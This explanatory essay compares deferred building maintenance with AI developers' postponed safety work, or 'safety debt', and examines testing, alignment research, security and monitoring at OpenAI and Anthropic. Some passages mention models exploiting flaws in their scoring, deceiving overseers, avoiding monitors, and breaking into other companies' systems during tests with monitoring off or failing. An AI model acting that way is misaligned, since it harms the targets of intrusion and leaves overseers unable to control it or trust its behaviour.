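# Deferred Physical Maintenance as an Analogy for Deferred AI Safety Work

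## What deferred maintenance is and what the comparison claims

Deferred maintenance is upkeep that the owner of a physical asset has put off past its due date. For example, a city might postpone repainting a steel bridge, a university might leave a roof leaking for another year, or an air base might patch pavement it had planned to replace. The postponed jobs form a maintenance backlog, which owners usually measure by the total cost of doing them. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that the companies building the most capable AI models postpone safety work in much the same way, and that this work also forms a backlog, which some of these writers call "safety debt". How well the comparison holds depends partly on the definition of deferred maintenance, which accountants and engineers have made fairly exact.

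In the United States, the standard definition of deferred maintenance comes from the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes accounting rules for federal agencies. FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 42* (2012) defines deferred maintenance and repairs as maintenance and repairs that an agency did not do when it should have, or when it had scheduled them, and has put off to a later period. Maintenance and repairs are activities that keep fixed assets in an "acceptable condition", such as preventive work and the replacement of parts. The definition excludes enlarging an asset, such as adding a storey to a barracks, or upgrading it to serve needs different from or much greater than its present ones.

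FASAB lets each agency's management decide what counts as "acceptable condition," and accepts that an agency may hold identical assets to different standards because they are in different locations. The size of a backlog therefore depends partly on the standard its owner chooses. Agencies must report delayed maintenance whatever the reason for the delay, including jobs that had funding but were postponed for more urgent work and jobs that never had funding. FASAB also includes information technology among the systems whose replacement counts as maintenance, even software an agency runs for its own use.

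Upkeep includes several different activities. Preventive work, such as changing filters or painting steel, is done before anything breaks. Repair restores something that has worn out or failed. FASAB's rules treat the two together, but the National Research Council's *Deferred Maintenance Reporting for Federal Facilities* (2001) pointed out that facilities managers regard them as separate activities with different objectives. Inspection identifies what other work is due but leaves the asset unchanged. Protective devices, such as fire pumps and relief valves, also need testing because they sit idle until an emergency, and a failed one can look exactly like a working one until somebody tries it. Engineers call the periodic trial a proof test and the fault it is meant to find a hidden failure.

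The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, also list "run-to-failure" as a recognised maintenance strategy. The owner lets a part break and then replaces it, which is often sensible for a light bulb. This does not count as deferred maintenance because no work was due before the part broke.

### Measuring a backlog

Agencies mostly estimate their backlogs through condition surveys, in which inspectors record a property's defects and price the repairs. They may also compare what they spent on upkeep with a forecast of what it should cost over an asset's life. The US government's estimated backlog was $390.6 billion on 30 September 2025, up from $369.6 billion a year earlier, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FY 2025 Required Supplementary Information* (2026). The Treasury warns that skipped upkeep can lead to safety hazards, poor service and higher costs later, but it does not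 book the sum as a liability, so the "debt" in "maintenance debt" is a metaphor even for physical maintenance.

Much of the recent growth comes from the military. *Installation Maintenance* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, puts the Defense Department's backlog at about $285 billion for fiscal year 2025, roughly double the $137 billion of five years earlier. The department uses a model to estimate what its buildings need each year and aims to fund 90 per cent of that, but the services have generally asked for about 80 per cent.

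A dollar total reveals little about condition, since a large owner will have a large backlog even when its buildings are in decent shape. Many agencies therefore use a facility condition index:

facility condition index = maintenance backlog ÷ current replacement value

The National Park Service's *NPS Asset Inventory Summary* gives 2018 figures for Mount Rainier National Park. The park's buildings had a backlog of $18.4 million and would have cost $221.9 million to replace, so their index was 0.083, or about 8 per cent. Its waste water systems had an index of 0.705, so the overdue work would have cost about 70 per cent as much as new systems. For the military as a whole, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, puts replacement value at $2,816 billion. GAO's $285 billion is about 10 per cent of that, if the two figures cover the same assets.

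The index measures money rather than danger, so a broken fire alarm hardly changes it. Federal agencies could once split their backlogs into critical and non-critical work, but FASAB dropped the split after finding three separate definitions of "critical" in use. A single number for postponed AI safety work may be hard to find, since even people who can inspect a physical asset have not agreed on one that captures risk.

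### How a frontier model is made, and where safety work comes in

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer first trains a very large neural network to predict text and other data, which takes months and a great deal of computing power (compute). Further training then shapes how the model behaves, partly through examples and ratings from people and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts automatically scored tasks, called environments, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The developer's staff often start using the model at this stage, before any customer does. The developer then releases the model, either through an app or paid interface it controls or by publishing the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. It cannot call published weights back.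 After release, the developer watches for misuse and faults, adjusts the safeguards around the model, and before long releases a successor.

Safety work happens at nearly every stage of a model's life. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon or whether it deceives the people it works for. Developers run them during training, before release and sometimes afterwards. Red-teamers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Other staff check the reinforcement learning environments for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Security teams protect the weights from theft and guard the computers that models run on, from the first day of training until the developer deletes the last copy. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal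 workings. Their findings may inform a particular release, but much of their work isn't tied to one.

Only part of AI safety work resembles maintenance. Repeating an evaluation after a model has changed is comparable to an inspection, and red-teaming a filter is close to a proof test. Interpretability is harder to classify. It is more like the metallurgical research that helped engineers understand cracks in beams than like a routine inspection, and under FASAB's definition an entirely new way of looking inside a model would probably count as an improvement rather than maintenance. So a developer that cuts its interpretability research may be making a mistake without deferring maintenance in the accounting sense.

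### Six claims and a test

People who compare postponed safety work with postponed maintenance tend to mean several things at once. Taken apart, the comparison comes to six claims:

1. The undone safety work was owed.
2. It stays owed, and it piles up.
3. It costs more to do later than it would have cost on time.
4. Inspection can find it.
5. The risk of harm rises gradually while the work waits.
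6. Postponing it saves the decision-maker money now.

Any of these claims could be true of AI while another is false, and a claim that holds for security patches may fail for interpretability. A general resemblance between the two fields therefore does little to establish any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) likewise rejects judging analogies by counting likenesses, because some likenesses have no bearing on the conclusion. Mary Hesse, whose 1966 account the entry discusses, instead required that the known similarities in the familiar case (the source) be causally connected to the further feature being inferred in the new case (the target). She also required that there be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind may operate in the target. Paul Bartha's later version loosens both conditions, requiring a clear connection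 in the source and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

The encyclopedia entry finds Hesse's causal condition on the right track but too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He based this on twelve other properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no cause connecting them to attraction by pointed rods. The analogy was still good, but Franklin treated it as grounds for an experiment. Passing either philosopher's test likewise does little more than make a conclusion plausible enough to investigate. The analogy can support the firmer conclusion that postponed AI safety work behaves like postponed maintenance only if the causes at work in buildings and bridges also operate in AI development. It therefore helps to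 identify the causes behind each claim.

Maintenance is owed because someone has set a schedule or condition standard and the asset has not met it. If the owner has chosen to run the asset until it fails, the undone work is not owed. For AI, the equivalent of the schedule or standard would have to be a law, a published commitment, or a statement about a model's safety that the developer cannot support without doing the missing work.

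Deferred work remains owed because the asset stays in use with its defect, so disposing of the asset ends the obligation. Krause (2025), testifying to Congress for GAO in *Federal Real Property*, reported an official estimate that disposing of 45 federal properties would save $3 billion in deferred maintenance. Frontier models have short working lives compared with buildings, so the claim that deferred work remains owed is less obvious for AI than it first sounds.

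When deferring maintenance raises its cost, the usual reason is that physical damage spreads. Water gets through a neglected roof and ruins the ceiling below. GAO's auditors heard of a milder case at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, where the parking area for B-52 bombers is more than 30 years past its expected life. The base had replaced about a third of the pavement by September 2024. It has spent about $3.5 million on repairs to the ageing surface, and its officials think this piecemeal approach has made the eventual replacement less cost-effective. The growth of the national backlog is much weaker evidence that delay raises costs, since a total can double because owners skipped more jobs, prices rose, or inspectors got better at counting. Model weights do not physically decay, so if postponed safety work does become more expensive, there must be another cause.

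Inspection works on buildings because wear leaves marks that a trained person can see, though people do not always properly record the defects they find. Army auditors inspecting barracks at three installations identified about 300 life, health or safety problems for which nobody had submitted a work order. Seventeen of the 37 organisations GAO interviewed that depend on military maintenance offices reported that those offices sometimes closed work orders before finishing the job.

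When a structure weakens gradually, the risk also rises gradually, and the owner can respond in steps. At Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia, several piers needed renovation, and one stayed in service with its weight rating lowered for safety. This pattern hardly applies to protective devices. GAO found fire alarms and suppression systems that did not work in barracks and aircraft hangars at the same base, so people had to stand watch for fires. One of those hangars had recently had an electrical fire. A sprinkler system that delivers no water gives as little protection on the first day of the fault as on the last. Since a good deal of AI safety work consists of safeguards against rare events, the sprinkler may be the better model for it, and in that case the fifth claim is somewhat doubtful even for physical maintenance.

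Deferring maintenance frees money in a fixed budget for other uses. Officials told GAO that the military services limit spending on facilities because weapons and combat units come first. The money is available immediately, but the consequences come later and often fall on other people. At Fort Benning in Georgia, some soldiers slept outdoors because of failed air conditioning and slow repairs. AI developers also have to choose between competing uses of limited resources, though they may be shorter of computing power, or of weeks before a competitor's launch, than of money.

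## How "safety debt" is defined

The term "safety debt" comes from software. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) described an investment management program that Wyatt Software's programmers had grown from a prototype, rewriting sections as they went. He compared releasing first-draft code to going into debt. The company releases its product sooner and repays the debt by rewriting the code. Until it does, the time programmers spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest. He thought a little debt was fine if the team repaid it promptly, but a large unpaid debt could bring an engineering organisation to a standstill.

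He later complained that people had taken this as permission to write code badly and fix it afterwards. He had meant code that reflected what the programmers understood at the time, which they would revise as they learned more. Programmers now use "technical debt" for both.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, applied the idea to programs that learn their behaviour from data. Drawing on experience at Google, they found that such programs build up debt in places where programmers don't usually look. Changing one input to a model can change how the model uses all the others. Debt can also come from outside the model. If a model has learned to work with a slightly miscalibrated signal from another team, it may get worse when that team corrects the calibration. Sculley and colleagues also mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost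 $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code in its system. A sudden loss like this doesn't fit Cunningham's idea of interest well, since he meant a steady drag on programmers' time.

In *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018) introduced safety debt as a form of technical debt. They were building Dronology, software that flies several small drones at once for jobs such as river rescue. The team worked in short cycles, each meant to produce a running version, but a version could run before it was safe. Early versions could fly several drones together but could not reliably keep them three metres apart. The team let field tests continue as long as flight routes did not overlap.

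Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser define safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions", in which a team gets a working version out before it meets its safety requirements. The missing collision avoidance was safety debt in this sense. The rule about routes made the tests safer, but the team still had to add collision avoidance.

### The definition for frontier AI

*Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) applies the term to frontier models. It defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. The approach it needs depends on its safety claims, which are statements, explicit or assumed, of what must be true for the system's use to be acceptable.

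Suppose a developer releases a model on the understanding that its filters stop people from getting help with weapons, but has tested the filters only in English. The assumption that they also work in Welsh and Korean is a safety claim, even if nobody wrote it down. The gap consists of the missing tests and any repairs the tests would show to be necessary. Three quantities describe it:

- **Principal** is the cost of closing the gap when it opens, which here means testing and fixing the filters before release.
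- **Interest** is the growth of that cost over time. It might grow because the developer has since built other products on the same filters, and each now needs its own fix.
- **Exposure** is the risk of harm while the gap stays open, in this case the chance that somebody asks in Korean and gets an answer.

The cost of closing the gap at any later date is therefore the principal plus the interest. This sum excludes exposure, which is a risk rather than an expense. A broken fire alarm, for example, has a small principal and a large exposure.

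Cunningham used "interest" to mean the extra work a team puts up with while the debt lasts, but the newer definition uses it to mean the rise in the cost of repayment. At Minot Air Force Base, the money spent patching the old bomber parking area is interest in Cunningham's sense, and any increase in the price of replacing the pavement would be interest in the newer sense. A postponed job can have one without the other, so anyone who says that safety debt "accrues interest" needs to say which they mean.

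Wallich and Douglas list four properties that make safety debt harder to manage than technical debt:

1. Capabilities and contexts shift unpredictably.
2. Closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem.
3. The harm falls largely on third parties.
4. Adversaries, and AI systems themselves, may actively exploit a gap.

Ordinary software has some of these problems too. Sculley and colleagues had already described models that go wrong when their surroundings change, and attackers look for unpatched programs of every kind. Safety debt differs more from technical debt in that it involves open scientific problems, whereas Cunningham's programmers knew how to rewrite their code and only had to find the time. Another major difference is that the system carrying the debt may exploit it. Unlike water coming through a roof, which does not search for the weakest part of the ceiling, a model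 trained to score well may find flaws in the scoring that raise its score.

### Technical debt and ethical debt in AI systems generally

Most research on debt in AI systems is about more ordinary software. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, searched four databases for work published since 2015, found 1,351 papers and kept 60. From these they listed 31 types of debt and sorted them by root cause into seven classes, such as data, model code and testing.

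Data debt, which includes untracked changes to datasets, appeared in 27 of the 60 studies (45 per cent). Glue code, the improvised code that joins components not designed to work together, appeared in 18 (30 per cent). Test debt, meaning missing or outdated tests, appeared in 17 (28 per cent). These figures measure how often researchers write about each type of debt, so they are a poor guide to how common it is in working systems.

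Tukur and colleagues then linked the debts to six safety concerns and 12 security concerns, and collected 34 guidelines for dealing with them, 26 of which are about security. Poor robustness, for example, is linked to data debt, known but unfixed bugs, and inadequate testing. The links are plausible but qualitative, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much a missing test raises the chance of an accident.

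The review covers AI-enabled systems in general. Its search terms included large language models, but many of its examples are applications such as fraud detection, loan approval and shopping recommendations. It supports the view that AI software accumulates technical debt that affects safety, but it does not establish whether frontier developers are putting off evaluations or security work.

In their review, Tukur and colleagues start with an engineering shortcut and look for the safety problems it could cause, whereas Wallich and Douglas start with a safety claim and look for whatever is missing. Under Wallich and Douglas's approach, a model with flawless code and careful documentation could still carry a large safety debt.

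Ethical debt, another of the 31 types, appeared in six studies. It builds up when developers neglect matters such as consent, privacy, transparency and fairness. One of the review's examples is a facial-recognition system that is released to the public without an ethical risk analysis and turns out to work poorly on under-represented groups. Ethical debt overlaps with safety debt when a safety claim concerns one of these matters, such as a claim that a medical model works equally well for all patients. Otherwise, a developer can have one kind of debt without the other, for example by training a safe model on data that people never agreed to share, or by treating everybody fairly but guarding its model weights badly.

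### A loan or a backlog?

People tend to use "safety debt" and "safety backlog" interchangeably, but a loan and a backlog come about differently. A borrower decides to take out a loan and knows the amount, interest rate and repayment date. A maintenance backlog can build up without any decision, because paint ages and jobs fall due whether or not anybody is paying attention.

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's definition of safety debt resembles a loan because it requires someone to have put other work first. Wallich and Douglas quote that definition but leave out the words "caused by prioritization decisions". Their own definition covers a gap with any cause, which makes it closer to a backlog than a loan, though they still call it "debt".

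Debt is an imperfect metaphor even in ordinary software. In *Technical Debt Quadrant*, the software writer Martin Fowler describes a careful team that realises only in hindsight what its design should have been, and at that moment finds itself in debt. He can think of no financial loan that works this way, and expects managers to find such a debt hard to understand. In *Technical Debt*, he adds that the metaphor often misleads people, partly because shortcuts start to slow a team down within weeks rather than months.

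For frontier AI, safety debt as a whole seems more like a backlog than a loan. A model acquires new users and new uses, outsiders discover new ways to attack it, and gaps appear that nobody chose to leave. The loan comparison fits the work a developer knowingly leaves undone to release a model sooner, although a borrower usually knows the terms and the developer does not. The backlog comparison is also imperfect, because it suggests physical decay and a list of jobs that a contractor could price.

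### Four hard cases

A check that nobody knew was needed is hard to fit into any definition of safety debt. During one Dronology test, the software handed control of a drone to a new operator whose handheld controller had its throttle fully down. The drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team had tested the handover and used it on many flights without considering the throttle's position. Afterwards, the team wrote a requirement that a drone should hover when control changes hands, and chose to train operators to check the throttle switch while it looked for a better solution.

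Under Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's definition, the team had no safety debt on this point before the crash, because it had not postponed anything. It took on the debt when it wrote the new requirement and kept flying without meeting it. Under Wallich and Douglas's definition, the debt existed from the start, because the team was relying on a false claim that a person could safely take over. This second definition describes the danger better, because the drone was just as likely to fall before anybody knew about the fault. But it also means a developer can have safety debt it had no way of knowing about, so having the debt does not by itself show negligence.

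A promised test that the developer skipped is much easier to classify. It counts as debt under both definitions, and it resembles a missed date in a maintenance schedule. But skipping the test also hides the size of the debt. The developer owed only the test if the model would have passed, but also owed repairs if it would have failed, which might mean retraining the model.

The most serious challenge to the definition is an alignment problem that nobody can solve. Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. For example, the case for releasing a model may depend on its never deceiving its overseers, which no existing method can establish. One could object that a debt with no known means of repayment is not a debt. Wallich and Douglas reply that "paydown unknown" is a valid entry in their proposed register of debts.

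The reply is reasonable as bookkeeping, because the hardest problems would go unrecorded if developers listed only the gaps they knew how to close. But an entry for a gap with no known fix has no principal, so nobody can calculate interest on it or add it to a total. It records only the exposure. The developer also hasn't deferred a solution, in the ordinary sense, if none existed. It may have deferred research towards one, and it has certainly chosen to rely on a claim it can't support.

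It could reverse that choice by restricting the model to uses where deception would do little harm. So developers can often reduce the debt without solving the scientific problem, though the lost business may be costly.

A developer can also open a gap by giving an old model new tools. Suppose a developer judged a chatbot acceptable because it could only write text for a person to read, then later connected the same model to email and let it run programs. The model might now carry out instructions contained in a hostile email. The Dronology team faced a simpler version of this problem when rescuers asked to launch drones from a boat. An existing command sent each drone back to its launch point, which was fine on land. But a boat could move after the launch, so the drone might come down in the water or hit someone. The team noticed this while planning the work and changed the command so that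 drones returned to a fixed spot on the bank.

Under FASAB's rules, the extra safety work would probably count as an upgrade rather than maintenance. Wallich and Douglas's definition covers it, though, because they compare the safety approach a system has with the one it needs now. For the same reason, the developer can avoid the debt by reviewing the safety case before connecting the tools. Skipping that review is a choice about safety, even if nobody thought of it as one.

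### Borrowed words and weaker standards

A safety case is a document in which engineers in fields such as nuclear power and defence argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a "through-life document", which engineers develop from the start of a project until they take the system out of service. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, complains that AI developers use this and other safety engineering terms without much of their original meaning. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this practice "safety revisionism".

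One of their examples is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which they say uses safety cases to help set targets for a model's safeguards. In established practice, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, analysts turn that into a threshold, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it, while AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs.

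Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military uses of AI, and they dismiss much of the concern about models' own behaviour as speculative. Their point about vocabulary doesn't depend on that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. It attributes some of the difficulty to the technology, since most AI risk standards predate frontier models and scientists still disagree.

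"Safety debt" is open to the same complaint, because it too came from engineers building a safety-critical system and its meaning later changed. Dropping the requirement for a prioritisation decision broadened the term but hardly weakened it. Replacing safety requirements with safety claims is riskier, because claims can be too vague to check. Dronology's drones had to stay at least three metres apart, which anyone with the flight data could verify. Khlaaf and Myers West quote frontier developers' claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", and object that these claims come with no numerical threshold and no definition of catastrophe.

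A developer with a claim that vague can report almost any amount of debt. Federal agencies have some of the same freedom in deciding what counts as "acceptable condition". Wallich and Douglas also count assumed claims, which helps a little because an outsider can argue that a developer is relying on something it never wrote down. It would help more if someone other than the developer set the minimum standard for those claims.

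## Which safety work AI developers have postponed

So far, AI developers have mostly set their own standards, in company policies, public pledges and voluntary promises to governments. The first claim, that developers owed the safety work they left undone, can be tested against these standards. Some laws now apply as well. Critics have their own standards, but they can't add the testing they want to a developer's schedule.

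Some kinds of safety work resemble a kind of maintenance more closely than others:

| Safety work | Nearest kind of maintenance | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Inspection, or a proof test when red-teamers attack a safeguard | Building inspectors know what rust looks like, while evaluators often look for behaviour nobody has seen before |
| Alignment and interpretability research | None that is close | Nobody knows how long the work will take or whether it will succeed |
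| Security of model weights and computers | Repair and hardening | Hardening against stronger attackers is closer to an upgrade |
| Monitoring of models in use | Protective devices, such as fire alarms | A model may try to avoid the monitor |

### Evaluations and red-teaming

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had fitted the model's tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet its leaders' launch date. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry.

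A member of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough time to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. The team had expected the short schedule, so it started dry runs a few weeks ahead, booked human evaluators in several cities, and agreed with executives that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners and would allow more time in future.

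OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, required these tests, and the company had promised the White House in 2023 to test new models rigorously. But OpenAI did carry out the tests, and neither commitment seems to have set a minimum length for them, so this looks more like a rushed inspection than a missed one.

OpenAI finished some of its other work on GPT-4o after the launch. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes how the company assessed the model's risks, came out on 8 August, about three months after the launch. OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access from early March until late June, so some were still looking for problems after the release. Part of this late work may have concerned multimedia features that OpenAI held back at launch to continue its safety work, in which case that part wasn't overdue.

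The late system card is harder to classify. OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or below. OpenAI therefore had to score the model before launch, but it didn't have to publish the score by then. The White House pledge also covered public transparency, so OpenAI was arguably obliged to publish such a document, though perhaps not by a particular date.

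Complaints about testing time returned in April 2025, when the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported testers' concerns that OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 model had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week.

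*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on eight people familiar with the matter, that described OpenAI's testing process as less thorough and short of resources. Shorter testing alone would not show that the process was worse, because a company can automate tests that people used to run by hand. OpenAI had promised to allow more time for testing after GPT-4o, though not six months for every model, and testing windows of less than a week are hard to reconcile with that promise.

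By July 2026, outside evaluators were having similar trouble. Some told Axios, for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that developers now gave them days rather than weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often had to share one access point with other testers, and its usage limits were too low for large evaluations.

Developers contributed to the constraints on safety testing, but so did the price of test material. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against governments.

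Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that companies give outside evaluators access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." A developer that gives an outside group three days of access may be unwise, but it hasn't broken a commitment unless it promised more.

That September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors".

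Several researchers thought this was far from enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. One assessor, Apollo Research, said it had to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company had not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

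OpenAI promised this access and has delivered part of it. The rest could still follow, since the programme was only weeks old at the end of November. More access would not settle every doubt about outside testing. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported open questions about the state of the science and evaluators' independence.

A fixed minimum testing period would make it easier to tell when a test is overdue. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by the LessWrong user annawang (2026), proposes that legislators require developers to test each new version of a powerful model for at least ten days before using it internally for anything else. The minimum might later rise to 90 days. This is still one critic's standard, but if it became law, evaluations would have something like a due date, as scheduled bridge inspections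 do.

### Alignment and interpretability research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received close to that amount.

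According to these sources, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computer chips, including routine requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the shortage existed from the start or worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

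OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. When the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned and complained publicly about the shortage, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes. They described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1 to 2 per cent.

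OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research is the strongest documented case of postponed safety work, because the company promised a specific amount over four years. It has since closed the team that was supposed to use that computing power. In principle, it could still keep the pledge before the period ends in July 2027. Doing so would take a smaller share of its computing power now, because the pledge was a share of what it had secured by mid-2023 and it has far more today.

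OpenAI owed the effort and not a solution, since nobody knows what the Superalignment team would have discovered with more chips.

It is easier to tell whether a developer has postponed interpretability work when the developer has made it part of a test. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to assess its models' tendencies regularly, partly by using interpretability, once the models can dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic reached that point and left interpretability out, it would be skipping part of a planned inspection.

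### Security

Anthropic also reduced its security commitments in the same February 2026 policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions set out the protections required at each level of model capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. One future requirement was Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND meant to stop even state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights.

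Version 3.0 drops the pause commitment and moves Security Level 4 into a list of industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

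The company kept its existing protections, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and controls against theft of model weights. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, such as "moonshot" research into defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. It describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, found that warning in a footnote. They think Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was more binding than it was. They still view the change fairly favourably, because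 they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a commitment it won't follow.

Anthropic reportedly argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit how capable its models were. Declaring that a model had reached the next level could have triggered very expensive protections or a pause. A bridge inspector has a similar incentive to underreport damage if their employer must pay for every closure.

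Whether Anthropic postponed anything depends on the definition. Under federal accounting rules, the move to Security Level 4 would probably count as an upgrade rather than maintenance, and it was not overdue if no model had reached the level that required it. Anthropic cancelled a future obligation before it fell due, but it still thinks the work is needed. Its new policy lists security roughly in line with Level 4 as likely necessary to keep catastrophic risk low, both when models can greatly help skilled teams make novel biological weapons and when they can dramatically speed up research. Under Wallich and Douglas's definition, Anthropic's safety debt shrank because the company now claims less, while the exposure stayed the same. Similarly, a maintenance backlog shrinks when the standard for "acceptable condition" is lowered.

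Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, so anyone checking whether the company kept a commitment has to find out which version was in force.

### Monitoring

Monitors watch what a model does so that people or other software can step in. The public versions of leading models run with monitors and filters, but the same models may have less protection inside the company. At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that developers had not deployed internal safeguards. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan called this a possible factor in recent incidents but did not point to a specific one.

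The companies had already acknowledged much of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during a test in which its models broke into another company's systems, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the models' activity. Anthropic said its models broke into three companies' systems during testing while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

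Switching safeguards off can be reasonable, because a developer testing whether a model can break into a computer has to let it try. Building managers who shut off a sprinkler system for repairs can post somebody to watch for fires until it works again. The equivalent for an AI test would be a separate monitor that the model can't reach. OpenAI's failed monitoring was a different problem, closer to an alarm that is switched on but doesn't ring.

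Chan was applying a critic's standard, and he didn't cite a law or promise that required these safeguards inside the companies. But both developers still owed the missing monitoring, because they were assuming that they could contain their models during dangerous tests and had not done the work needed to support that unwritten safety claim.

OpenAI has since described a much fuller system of layered internal monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). Probes first read a model's internal activity, and then another model reviews its behaviour. Further automated investigation follows, and people respond to the findings. The company tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits and red-teaming.

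In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigned safeguards to each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse after release. The document describes current practice and doesn't clearly promise to continue it, but outsiders can use it to check OpenAI's later conduct, such as whether it still monitors models during internal use.

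### Grades and legal duties

A developer can do badly on safety without breaking a promise. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts graded nine developers in July. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI fell to a C from a C+ the previous winter, and Google DeepMind also received a C. Meta received a D+, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for "existential safety" were worse, with a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, a D for Google DeepMind and an F for everyone else.

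Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic therefore has both the best grade and a record of retreating from its commitments. Counting broken promises would make a developer that never promised anything look better than it is. The index avoids this problem by applying the same standard to every developer, but it measures the quality of safety work, not how much of it is overdue.

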